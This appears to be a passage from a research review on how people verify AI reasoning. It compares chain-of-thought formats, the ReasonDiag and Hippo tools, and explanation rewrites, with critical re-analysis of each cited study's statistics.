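This works only if the link leads to the right place. *GenProve* (2026) reports that models often cite a source on the right topic but pick a sentence that doesn't support the claim. People may not look closely enough to notice. According to the research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), adding sources makes people more confident in an AI system's answers, but they often don't open the sources. Those who do are better at judging when to rely on the answer, though they still sometimes trust it too much. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that people engage more with evidence placed next to the answer than with a link to an outside page.

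Later experiments suggest that showing sources is safer when readers have to draw the conclusion themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to use an AI fact-checker to help them judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Some saw only its search results and selected quotations, while others also saw its reasoning and verdicts. The results below are for sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

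| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

As with HoT, people who saw the full version did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. In a later round, when the same pool of participants had more practice, evidence alone no longer improved accuracy, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores reduced it.

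*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar contrast among people checking AI answers against a document. Retrieved passages let them work faster than the full text did, with comparable quality. Explanations written by a language model also made them fast, but they relied on the explanations too much and were less accurate.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied people making tutoring decisions with AI suggestions, has the result that fits worst with HoT. Wrong suggestions misled people, but highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on how often they followed them. Both results may be right, because those highlights supported a suggested decision, not the steps of a calculation. To find out whether the harm in HoT is general, researchers would need to repeat its comparison with more students and count the timeouts separately.

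## Six ways of laying out reasoning, compared on the same problems

Lim and colleagues showed 50 students right and wrong solutions to the same problems in six formats, ranging from a direct answer to a filled-in template. They conclude that people prefer formats with more visible structure but check better with a plain chain of thought. The claim about checking has some support. When students marked a step in a wrong solution as faulty, they were correct 21 times out of 22 with a plain chain, but only 12 times out of 21 when the solution began with a plan. The evidence for the preference claim is much weaker, since the plan format beat the plain chain by only 13 votes to 11.

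### The formats

The table shows the printer problem in each format. The printer prints 12 pages a minute, runs for 5 minutes, jams for 2, and runs for 3 more. The wording is invented, but the layouts follow the study's descriptions.

| Format | Solution |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96 pages. |
| Plain chain of thought | The printer runs for 5 minutes and then for 3, which makes 8 minutes. 8 × 12 = 96. |
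| Majority vote | Chain 1: 5 + 3 = 8 minutes, and 8 × 12 = 96. Chain 2: 60 pages before the jam and 36 after it make 96. Chain 3: 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 minutes, and 10 × 12 = 120. Two of three chains give 96. |
| Plan, then solution | Plan: find the running time, then multiply it by the speed. Solution: the running time is 5 + 3 = 8 minutes. 8 × 12 = 96. |
| Ordered subproblems | How long did the printer run? 5 + 3 = 8 minutes. How many pages did it print? We already know that it ran for 8 minutes, so 8 × 12 = 96. |
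| Reusable template | Template: output = rate × working time, leaving out any stoppages. Here the rate is 12 and the working time is 5 + 3 = 8, so the output is 96. |

Researchers developed the last five formats to make models more accurate, not to help people check their answers. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested the plain chain by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. An OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

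Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the majority vote in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write 40 chains for each question, with some randomness so that the chains differed, and took the most common answer. They reasoned that correct chains would agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones. The vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. But it gives a human checker more chains to read, and a count of how many agree doesn't show which step is wrong.

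Researchers introduced plans to stop models from skipping steps. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, found a missing step in 12 of 100 arithmetic solutions by GPT-3. Telling the model to make a plan and then carry it out raised its accuracy on GSM8K only from 56.4% to 58.2%. A more detailed instruction, which Lim and colleagues used, raised it to 59.3%.

Solving subproblems in order helps when a problem is longer than the examples in the prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), a model first lists simpler questions, then answers them in order with the earlier answers in its prompt. When asked to join the last letters of twelve words, the model got 74.0% right this way and 31.8% with an ordinary chain of thought.

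Templates let a model reuse earlier solutions. In *Buffer of Thoughts* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a model extracts the key quantities and constraints from a problem, retrieves the most similar template from a library, and fills it in. It then writes a general template from the new solution and adds it to the library if the library has nothing similar. Lim and colleagues began with the 21 templates supplied with the original software, all of them for mathematics. But a third of their problems were factual questions, so the format may not have had a fair test.

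### The experiment

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve problems from three collections: GSM8K, HotPotQA (factual questions that require combining several passages) and BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles about logic, dates and symbols). They kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140, nine from each collection. This meant no format could look better just because GPT-5 had solved more problems with it, but the remaining problems were probably easier than average.

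To test error detection, the researchers put either a wrong calculation or a false premise into some of the solutions to nine of these problems. For each of the six arithmetic and puzzle problems, they wrote a faulty solution in all six formats. For each of the three factual questions, they wrote faulty solutions in only two formats, subproblems and templates, where they could change a fact without altering the source passages. This gave 6 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 42 faulty solutions.

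Each participant worked on three problems from one collection. They identified important steps for the first, looked for errors in the second, and for the third rated how much they would rely on the reasoning and how easy it was to understand. They saw each problem in all six formats, in random order. The participants came from courses taught by the principal investigator at Oregon State University, and the study did not test their ability.

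Seeing the same problem six times makes errors easier to notice. In the printer problem, a solution that gives 120 pages stands out once the reader has seen two that give 96. The random order spreads this advantage evenly across the formats, but someone checking a single solution wouldn't have it. The repetition may also explain why participants caught at least 92% of the faulty solutions in every format, so no format could do much better than the others.

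| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Correct step named | Reliance (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 (6%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain chain of thought | 11 (22%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 (26%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 3.88 | 3.62 |
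| Ordered subproblems | 11 (22%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Reusable template | 7 (14%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 3.54 | 3.08 |

The other five participants saw no difference between the formats. The majority vote has larger counts because each participant judged three chains separately.

The direct answers must have included more than the one in the printer example, since participants had to say which step was wrong. The prompt only posed the question and didn't forbid an explanation, so GPT-5 probably included some working. The format is therefore a poor substitute for an answer with no reasoning.

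### Did people check better with a plain chain?

Lim and colleagues emphasize that false alarms were 2.7 times as common with subproblems as with a plain chain, but this compares five false alarms with two. The paper reports no significance tests, so the p-values below come from applying Fisher's exact test to its counts. This test estimates how often a difference at least as unlikely as the observed one would arise if the format had no effect. For false alarms, p is 0.24 for subproblems and 0.42 for plans, each compared with the plain chain, so neither difference is convincing.

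The researchers would have needed about 110 judgments of correct solutions per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 7.7% and 20.8%, but they had about 25. They also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, so some participants counted as raising false alarms may only have been unsure.

A difference in false alarms between plain chains and subproblems could also come from the type of question. The plain chains included no faulty answers to factual questions, so if participants were spread evenly over the three collections, about 17 of the 26 correct plain chains answered factual questions. The subproblems did include them, so fewer of the correct subproblem solutions answered factual questions. The paper gives only totals, not the promised results for each collection.

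Adding up the judgments of right and wrong solutions makes the formats look even more alike:

| Format | Wrong solutions caught | All solutions judged correctly | Correct step named, out of all wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 46 of 50 (92%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 46 of 50 (92%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Majority vote | 43 of 46 | 134 of 150 (89%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |
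| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 44 of 50 (88%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 | 43 of 50 (86%) | 19 of 26 (73%) |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |

The plain chain had the fewest false alarms but also the lowest detection rate, and its overall accuracy was the same as the direct answer's. The best and worst single-solution formats differed by three correct judgments in fifty, which is too little to justify choosing one over another.

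The differences in error localization are larger. The percentages in the paper leave out anyone who answered "I cannot determine" or missed the error completely. On that measure, the plain chain beat the plan format (p = 0.004), the template (p = 0.002) and the direct answer (p = 0.005). If people who named no step count as failures, as in the last column above, the p-values rise to 0.011, 0.003 and 0.03. Because there are several comparisons, the 0.03 for the direct answer is weak evidence.

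Subproblems did almost as well as the plain chain. They scored 90.5% on the paper's measure (p = 0.61 for the difference) and 73% when every wrong solution counts (p = 0.29). So the results don't show that dividing a solution into labelled parts makes its errors harder to locate.

One possible explanation is that plans and templates describe the same step twice, while a solution divided into subproblems usually states each step once. For example, the plan for the printer problem might wrongly say to include the jam in the running time, and the solution might then calculate 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A reader could reasonably mark either the plan or the calculation as the error, but the scoring accepts only the step where the researchers injected it. This is a guess, because Lim and colleagues don't report which wrong steps people chose.

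Participants also had more trouble identifying the type of error in plan-format solutions. After naming a step, they chose a type of error from a list. None of the 12 who found the right step in a plan-format solution chose the right type, compared with 11 of 19 for subproblems and 10 of 21 for the plain chain. The format itself may not be the cause, since the injected errors may have been less clear in plan-format solutions.

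Even the low p-values for localization may overstate the evidence. The 24 judgments of faulty plain chains covered only six solutions, as did the 24 judgments of faulty plans. Fisher's test treats the judgments as independent, but two or three plans with ambiguous errors could account for most of the gap. A better test would use many more faulty solutions, even if fewer people judged each one.

The interactive formats that improved checking in the earlier arithmetic study shared one underlying solution, but GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each of these six formats. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the length, wording and level of detail may therefore have changed along with the structure.

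### Did people prefer the formats that served them worse?

At the end of the session, participants chose the format they had found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs. The plan format and the plain chain received 13 and 11 votes. If those 24 people had chosen between the two by coin toss, the split would have been at least that uneven about 84% of the time. Plans, subproblems and templates together received 31 votes, an average of about ten each, which is slightly fewer than the plain chain received.

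The plain chain looks even more popular on eight more specific questions, where it was chosen 91 times in total, compared with 87 for plans and 83 for subproblems.

| Which format was best for ... | Plain chain | Plan | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the problem was solved | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| Seeing how the steps relate | 6 | 15 | 11 |
| Tracing the answer to earlier steps | 18 | 10 | 5 |
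| Detecting incorrect steps | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| Identifying where the reasoning went wrong | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Judging whether the reasoning was reliable | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Feeling confident about whether to trust it | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Evaluating it critically | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Lim and colleagues say that participants thought subproblems best supported both detecting and locating errors, but their own counts show that the plain chain came first for detection. Participants judged fairly well which formats helped them locate errors. They most often chose subproblems and the plain chain, which had the two highest localization scores, and only five chose plans.

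Participants' opinions diverged most from their performance on the question about confidence. Sixteen people said that plans made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, and four said this of the plain chain, but participants located only half of the errors in plans. A plan may make a solution seem well organized before the reader has checked any of it. However, the confidence question was one of eight, and the study wasn't designed to explain the answers.

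*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) offers much more evidence that people can misjudge what helps them. In the study, 126 people used plans written by language models to answer 300 multi-step questions. The researchers collected 4,388 attempts to follow a plan and 5,584 comparisons between plans. People's preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped, and people were about as successful with plans they disliked as with plans they liked. Preferences were strongly linked to a plan's brevity and its similarity to the question, but neither predicted whether the plan would help. The participants were following plans to find an answer, so the result may not apply directly to checking a finished solution.

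### Ratings of trust

The plain chain received the highest average rating for reliance, 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for the plan format. Individual ratings varied by more than a point, so this gap could easily be chance. The plain chain's lead in ease of understanding is more convincing. It averaged 4.12, about a point higher than templates and 0.8 points higher than subproblems.

Participants also said whether they would verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (no). The averages were 2.64 for plans, 2.46 for subproblems and 2.44 for the plain chain, all on the side of verifying, though Lim and colleagues warn that the preferred formats combine high trust with low willingness to verify. People were most inclined to verify the direct answer, at 1.84.

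None of these ratings can show whether trust was well placed. Lim and colleagues injected errors only into the detection-task problems, so participants apparently rated their trust in correct solutions, which they would have been right to rely on.

### Agreement on which steps are key

A checker with little time might start with the most important steps, so Lim and colleagues asked participants to identify them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

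α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Participants named the key step, a step that added an important supporting fact or check, and a step where the reasoning switched to another interpretation or approach.

| Format | Agreement on key step (α) | Agreement on supporting step (α) | Named a change of approach |
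|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.34 | 0.48 | 48% |
| Plain chain of thought | 0.30 | 0.07 | 58% |
| Majority vote | 0.37 | 0.19 | 45% |
| Plan, then solution | 0.26 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Ordered subproblems | 0.19 | 0.05 | 56% |
| Reusable template | 0.11 | 0.09 | 64% |

Agreement on the key step was low in every format, and lowest for subproblems and templates. This may be partly because the question asked for the step that most directly leads to the answer or is most important for generating it. In the printer problem, the final multiplication leads most directly to 96, but the decision to leave out the jam is arguably more important, so two people could understand the solution equally well and choose different steps.

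The question about changes of approach is even harder to interpret. Lim and colleagues count the move from a plan to its solution as a change of approach, and conclude that about two in five participants missed it. But carrying out a plan doesn't change the approach, so "none" would be a reasonable answer. Nearly half of the participants also named a change in the direct answer, which has no plan.

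## Marking suspect steps automatically in long reasoning

A reasoning trace can run to a hundred steps or more, and few people will check that many one by one. ReasonDiag, a tool that Chen and colleagues built for such traces, automatically marks suspect steps. In a test on 13 traces, it caught about 80% of the faulty sentences, but about 70% of its flags were false. Sixteen people who tried it rated it highly, but the researchers didn't compare it with plain text, so it's unclear whether it helps people find more errors.

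### Why long traces are hard to read

The 13 traces come from a collection of 1,236 gathered from early reasoning models for *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). The traces averaged 4,418 tokens. People with graduate degrees marked errors by section because there were too many steps to judge individually. They found that 27% of the sections were redundant. About two-thirds of the models' attempts to reconsider their work produced nothing useful.

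Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, who read a trace that contained errors and described how they looked for them. One started by judging whether the model's plan was reasonable, another by going to the key assumptions and results, and another by looking for repetition as a sign of trouble.

Self-corrections make it especially hard to trace a conclusion back to its premises. In a long version of the printer problem, a model might put the running time at 10 minutes in step 12, correct it to 8 in step 40, and use 10 again in step 75. A reader would have to remember the correction to notice the mistake. One participant complained that the model forgot the logic it had used earlier, and another asked for a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors. The survey is evidence of what users find difficult, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many errors the nine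 participants found.

### How ReasonDiag works

ReasonDiag splits the trace into sentences. GPT-5 labels each one by its role, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing doubt, and sets aside those with nothing to check. It then lists the premises of each remaining sentence, meaning the earlier sentences on which that sentence directly relies. A fact-checking program then searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and the logic solver Z3 checks whether conclusions follow from their premises.

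The earlier Hubble question, which asks how many years passed from the telescope's launch to 2025, shows how this works. Sentences 2 and 3 below come from the paper, and the others are invented to complete the trace.

| | Sentence | Role | Relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let us start with the launch year. | Plan | – | Nothing to check |
| 2 | The Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992. | Recalled fact | – | Wrong: the launch was in 1990 |
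| 3 | So we compute 2025 − 1992. | Calculation | Question, 2 | Follows, but inherits the wrong date |
| 4 | That gives 33. | Calculation | 3 | Follows, but inherits the wrong date |
| 5 | So 33 years have passed. | Answer | Question, 4 | Follows, but inherits the wrong date |

ReasonDiag draws each sentence of the reasoning as a circle and joins it to its premises with lines. A sentence that seems sound but depends on a faulty one is green with a red outline. In one example, the answer is wrong (it should be 35), and the only mistake is in sentence 2. A reader can start at the answer, follow the red lines back to sentence 2, and click on it to see the evidence about a launch date.

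One participant, a mathematics undergraduate, used the tool this way on a 97-step trace. She started at the answer and followed the red lines back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

The method for linking sentences comes from *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025), which defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. An extra premise does little harm, but a missing one can make a sound step look unjustified. The better models tested found about 90% or more of the premises in ordinary solutions to mathematics problems, but models may find fewer in long traces with many reversals.

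Mukherjee and colleagues also found that models detect more inherited errors when they see only a step's premises instead of everything before it. In wrong solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o's accuracy on steps with inherited errors rose from 13% to 45%, while its accuracy on correct steps fell from 96% to 94%. All the models did better on solutions with injected errors than on solutions with naturally occurring errors, so tests that use only injected errors may overstate how accurate automatic checkers are.

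### What the logic check should test

A conclusion follows from its premises if it can't be false when they are all true. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) describes the standard way to test this with a solver. The program adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and checks whether all the statements can be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows.

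Suppose the premises are that the launch was in 1990 and that the number of years is 2025 minus the launch year:

| Conclusion | Can it be true with the premises? | Can its negation? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years have passed | Yes | No | Follows |
| 33 years have passed | No | Yes | Contradicts the premises |
| Hubble still worked in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Needs another premise |

Chen and colleagues describe their check differently, as a program that encodes the premises and the conclusion and uses Z3 to test whether they are satisfiable, meaning that they can all be true together. They say that any small leap or unstated assumption produces an unsatisfiable result. But the claim that Hubble still worked in 2025 is a leap, and the premises are satisfiable with either the claim or its negation.

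The program may run the standard test, and the paper may just misdescribe the result. But if the program really checks only whether the premises and conclusion can be true together, it will catch contradictions and miss the leaps in reasoning that the researchers particularly wanted to catch.

The logic-checking tool in *VeriCoT* distinguishes all three cases in the table. When a step needs another premise, the tool looks for one in the question, the source document or common sense. Ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated, so adding them greatly raises the pass rate. On biomedical questions, 25% of the chains of thought passed, compared with 3% for a version that didn't add premises. The model had answered 81% of the questions correctly, so even with added premises, the check rejected most of the reasoning behind correct answers.

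A strict check can also reject a valid step because the writer listed its premises incompletely. Ansari and Liza applied the standard test to logical derivations written by people, who had listed the premises for each step. Of the 230 steps that failed, 191 passed once the program had all the premises of the problem. Only 21 were errors in human reasoning, and the other 18 came from bad translations into logic or mistakes in the dataset.

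ReasonDiag could raise false alarms for the same reasons, since GPT-5 both selects the premises and translates them into logic. Contradictory premises can instead lead it to miss errors, because any conclusion follows from them. A long trace may well contain contradictions, such as a claim and its later correction. Ansari and Liza test for contradictions separately, but Chen and colleagues don't mention doing so.

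### How often the flags are right

The 13 test traces contain 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 are checkable. Ten annotators, one of them an author of the paper, labelled the errors, including those the model later corrected. Chen and colleagues compared ReasonDiag with two prompts that asked GPT-5 to find the errors directly. The better prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence.

| Method | Recall (share of errors flagged) | Precision (share of flags that are right) |
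|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.801 | 0.306 |
| Yes-or-no prompt | 0.658 | 0.432 |
| Prompt adapted from He and colleagues | 0.041 | 0.051 |

On average, a reader has to examine about three of ReasonDiag's flags to find one real error, but precision ranged from 0.79 on one trace to 0.05 on another. Its advantage in recall over the yes-or-no prompt is uncertain. ReasonDiag caught a larger share of the errors on seven traces, the same share on three and a smaller share on three. A paired t-test on the published figures gives p ≈ 0.10.

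Chen and colleagues argue that recall matters more than precision. If the tool misses an error, the reader either never notices it or has to search the whole trace. A false flag only gives the reader one more check to make, within a much smaller set of sentences.

This argument depends on the flagged set being much smaller, and often it wasn't. The paper doesn't give the number of flags, but the rates for each trace allow an estimate. On one trace, ReasonDiag must have flagged about 130 of the 150 checkable sentences to catch 10 errors. Across all 13 traces, it probably flagged about half of the correct sentences, while the yes-or-no prompt flagged about 15%. By these estimates, ReasonDiag was worse at telling faulty sentences from correct ones (d′ of roughly 0.8, against 1.5 for the prompt). It seems to have caught more errors mostly by flagging more sentences.

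Some false flags come from deliberate choices. For example, ReasonDiag marks a claim as an error if the search finds no evidence about it or conflicting evidence. Others spread from one sentence to the next. In one trace, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The search found a related but different claim and treated it as a refutation, which led to a run of 18 flagged sentences.

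About 44% of the false flags spread this way. Chen and colleagues point out that a reader can trace a run of flags back to its source and dismiss them together. But even if readers dismissed all of these flags, more than half of the rest would still be false.

A better measure might be whether the tool finds the first wrong step, since that is the step the reader needs to fix. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) scores methods this way and also counts how often they leave a sound trace unmarked. Chen and colleagues report neither figure. All 13 of their traces contained errors, so their test can't show how many flags would appear on a sound trace.

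Newer models may raise fewer false alarms. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marked errors in solutions with wrong answers, and a second model confirmed 42 of 48 sampled marks. But no person checked the marks, and the sample doesn't measure how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports much worse results on long software tasks. Two large models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5, identified the exact step that caused a failure less than 20% of the time.

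### What users thought of ReasonDiag

The 16 interview participants came from a local university, and most used reasoning models almost every day. After a demonstration and time to explore the tool, they used it to examine two traces, one on an arithmetic problem and one on a question about baseball statistics. They had to judge whether the reasoning was correct, find the errors and explain them.

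Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, 6.06 for diagnosing them and 6.00 for judging correctness. The lowest rating reported was 5.44, for how clearly the overview showed errors spreading. One participant said that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps they connected. Another said that finding the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning. Chen and colleagues similarly found that people could diagnose factual errors immediately from the evidence but took longer to diagnose subtle logical errors.

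These ratings measure perceived usefulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag helps people more than plain text does, but every participant used ReasonDiag, and the paper doesn't report how many found the errors. They might have found just as many errors in the plain text. With so many false flags, they might also have rejected sound steps. A fair test would give some people the plain trace, others the trace with flags, and others the full tool, and would include traces without errors.

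*ReTrace* (2025) presents a similar tool, an interactive display that groups and summarizes the steps of a trace. In a study, 18 people used both the display and raw traces. They understood the reasoning better with the display and reported less mental effort. This suggests that organizing a trace can help people understand it, even without error flags.

### Letting users edit the reasoning

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that lets users change a model's reasoning before the model answers. Hippo turns a trace from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a tree of topics, which appears on screen one node at a time. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate nodes. When the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as the budget for a trip, Hippo pauses and prompts the user for it. DeepSeek-R1 then writes its answer from the edited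 reasoning.

Sixteen people tried both Hippo and a plain-text version of the reasoning that they could also edit. They used each to consider a personal dilemma, either whether to take over their ageing parents' finances or whether to confront a friend who was taking advantage of their hospitality. They then rated the two versions out of 7:

| Rating | Plain text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
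| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Layout makes the logic easy to understand | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Would use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

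Pang and colleagues made a fairer comparison than Chen and colleagues because every participant used both versions and could edit both. But the study compared nine ratings, so some differences could easily reach significance by chance. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons (Holm's method), only the gains in control and in making sense of the topics remain significant.

According to the abstract, Hippo also lets users quickly spot and interrupt faulty reasoning, but the study didn't measure this. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the study can't show whether people had good reason to feel more confident.

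Participants rarely edited the tree unless Hippo prompted them with a question, but all of them responded when it did. One participant explained that with plain text, she knew she could edit but didn't know where to start. ReasonDiag's flags might also show readers where to start, though not if there are too many.

Editing may also make people less critical of the answer, because it now reflects their own views. One participant said that he trusted Hippo's final response to match his feedback. Of the others, seven were more cautious about the answer than with plain text, seven were less cautious, and two were about equally cautious.

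## Rewriting explanations so that errors show

ReasonDiag adds warnings to the model's reasoning without changing it. A model can instead rewrite the explanation to make mistakes easier to see, while keeping the answer the same. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested several such rewrites in *Justified or Just Convincing?* Numbering the steps and changing the style didn't reliably help. Two rewrites that added outside information did better. One points out where other solutions to the problem disagree, and the other marks claims that a stronger model has checked. The gains were modest, and only language models judged the rewritten explanations, so it's unclear whether people would benefit.

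### Balanced verifiability

Zhu and colleagues measure how well raters judge answers when given an explanation. Raters first see only the question and the answer and say whether the answer is right. Zhu and colleagues then sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the rater accepted it, to account for how hard each answer is to judge without an explanation. The raters then judge each answer again with the explanation. Balanced verifiability is the share of these second judgments that are correct in each group, averaged across the four groups with equal weight.

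The first column of figures below comes from the study and covers Tulu 3.1's solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K. Tulu 3.1 is a small open model. The other two columns show invented raters.

| Group | Tulu's solutions | Accepts everything | Repeats her first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, accepted at first | 0.424 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, rejected at first | 0.827 | 0 | 1 |
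| Right answer, rejected at first | 0.827 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answer, accepted at first | 0.951 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.757 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For Tulu's solutions, the score is (0.424 + 0.827 + 0.827 + 0.951) ÷ 4 = 0.757. A rater who accepts everything judges all the right answers correctly but none of the wrong ones, so she scores 0.5. Rejecting everything also gives 0.5.

The last column shows that a rater who ignores the explanation and sticks to her first verdict also scores 0.5, however good that verdict was. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the explanation helped. Suppose a rater makes careless slips and has an 80% chance of being right each time she judges an answer, with or without an explanation. She will correct 80% of her earlier mistakes just by judging again, and score 0.8 even if the explanation made no difference. Comparing two versions of an explanation for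 the same answers avoids this problem, because the four groups stay the same.

### Students did as well from the answer alone

In the study's one experiment with people, nineteen undergraduates judged solutions to 40 competition-level problems from the MATH500 collection. Half of the solutions had wrong answers. Each student judged eight problems from the answer alone and eight others with the full explanation. They had up to four minutes per problem, could not use scratch paper, and earned more for higher accuracy.

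The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. These percentages fit 127 and 123 correct judgments out of 152, a gap of four judgments. If the judgments are treated as independent, the result is compatible with anything from explanations lowering accuracy by about 11 points to raising it by about 6.

Unlike Zhou and colleagues' study of interactive formats, this experiment also had students judge answers without an explanation. The comparison suggests that many of them solved the problems themselves and had little use for the model's working. They were also unusually well prepared, because to take part they had to pass a test in which they checked six solutions and identified the wrong step in any faulty ones. Explanations may help more when people can follow a solution but couldn't have found it themselves.

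The explanations might still have saved time. Zhu and colleagues recorded how long each judgment took, how confident the students were and how helpful they found each explanation, but don't report these results. They also don't give separate figures for right and wrong answers, so readers can't tell whether the explanations led the students to accept more wrong answers.

### How far models can stand in for the students

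Three small models from 2025 (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged the same 40 answers. When they had to reply at once, they were right 55.0% of the time from the answer alone and 84.8% with the explanation. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations help weaker raters. But they had chosen the problems so that quick verdicts by models were wrong on half of them, which made a score near 50% from the answer alone almost inevitable. When the models could reason before giving a verdict, the explanation helped much less, raising their accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8%.

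For the rest of the study, the models reasoned briefly before judging the answer alone and replied at once when they had the explanation. These settings came closest to the students' verdicts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between a model's verdicts and a student's, measured by kappa, was 0.48 for the answer alone and 0.50 with the explanation. Because half the answers were wrong, a kappa of 0.50 means that the two gave the same verdict about three times out of four.

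A kappa of 0.50 is within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists for agreement between people on subjective ratings of text. It is below the 0.68 to 0.79 in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) between people who checked answers against a reference answer. The second comparison is closer, because whether a mathematical answer is right isn't subjective. The most useful comparison would be with how well the students agreed with each other, which the paper doesn't report.

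A bigger problem is that two raters who are usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes are unrelated. With the explanation, the models were right 84.8% of the time and the students 80.9%. If their mistakes were unrelated and equally common on right and wrong answers, they would agree on 71.5% of the answers (0.848 × 0.809 + 0.152 × 0.191), which gives a kappa of about 0.43. With the answer alone, the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.47, almost exactly the observed value.

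So the agreement is mostly what we would expect from two fairly accurate raters, and is only weak evidence that the same explanations mislead models and people. That is enough to justify using models to screen many rewrites cheaply, but we can't assume that a rewrite that helps a model rater will help a person, especially since the students never saw a rewritten explanation or a factual question.

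### Preference training and persuasive mistakes

Developers usually train a chat model first on example answers, and then on pairs of answers so that it learns to write the kind raters prefer. Zhu and colleagues tested two small models before and after this second stage. Before preference training, the explanation exposed 71.7% of Tulu's wrong answers on GSM8K that raters had accepted without it. Afterward, it exposed 60.2%. The researchers suggest that more fluent writing makes wrong answers more convincing.

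Tulu's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2% at the same stage, so the remaining mistakes were probably on harder problems, which could also explain the 11.5-point drop. The drop is weak evidence by itself, because the paper gives three different values for this same group of answers from the final version of the model (65.6%, 50.6% and 42.4%) without explaining why they differ.

The full results cover eight comparisons, across two models and four collections of problems. In all eight, raters accepted more of the answers they had rejected at first, both wrong and right. The overall score fell in two comparisons, both on GSM8K, and rose in the other six. Preference training seems to have made the explanations more persuasive whether the answer was right or wrong.

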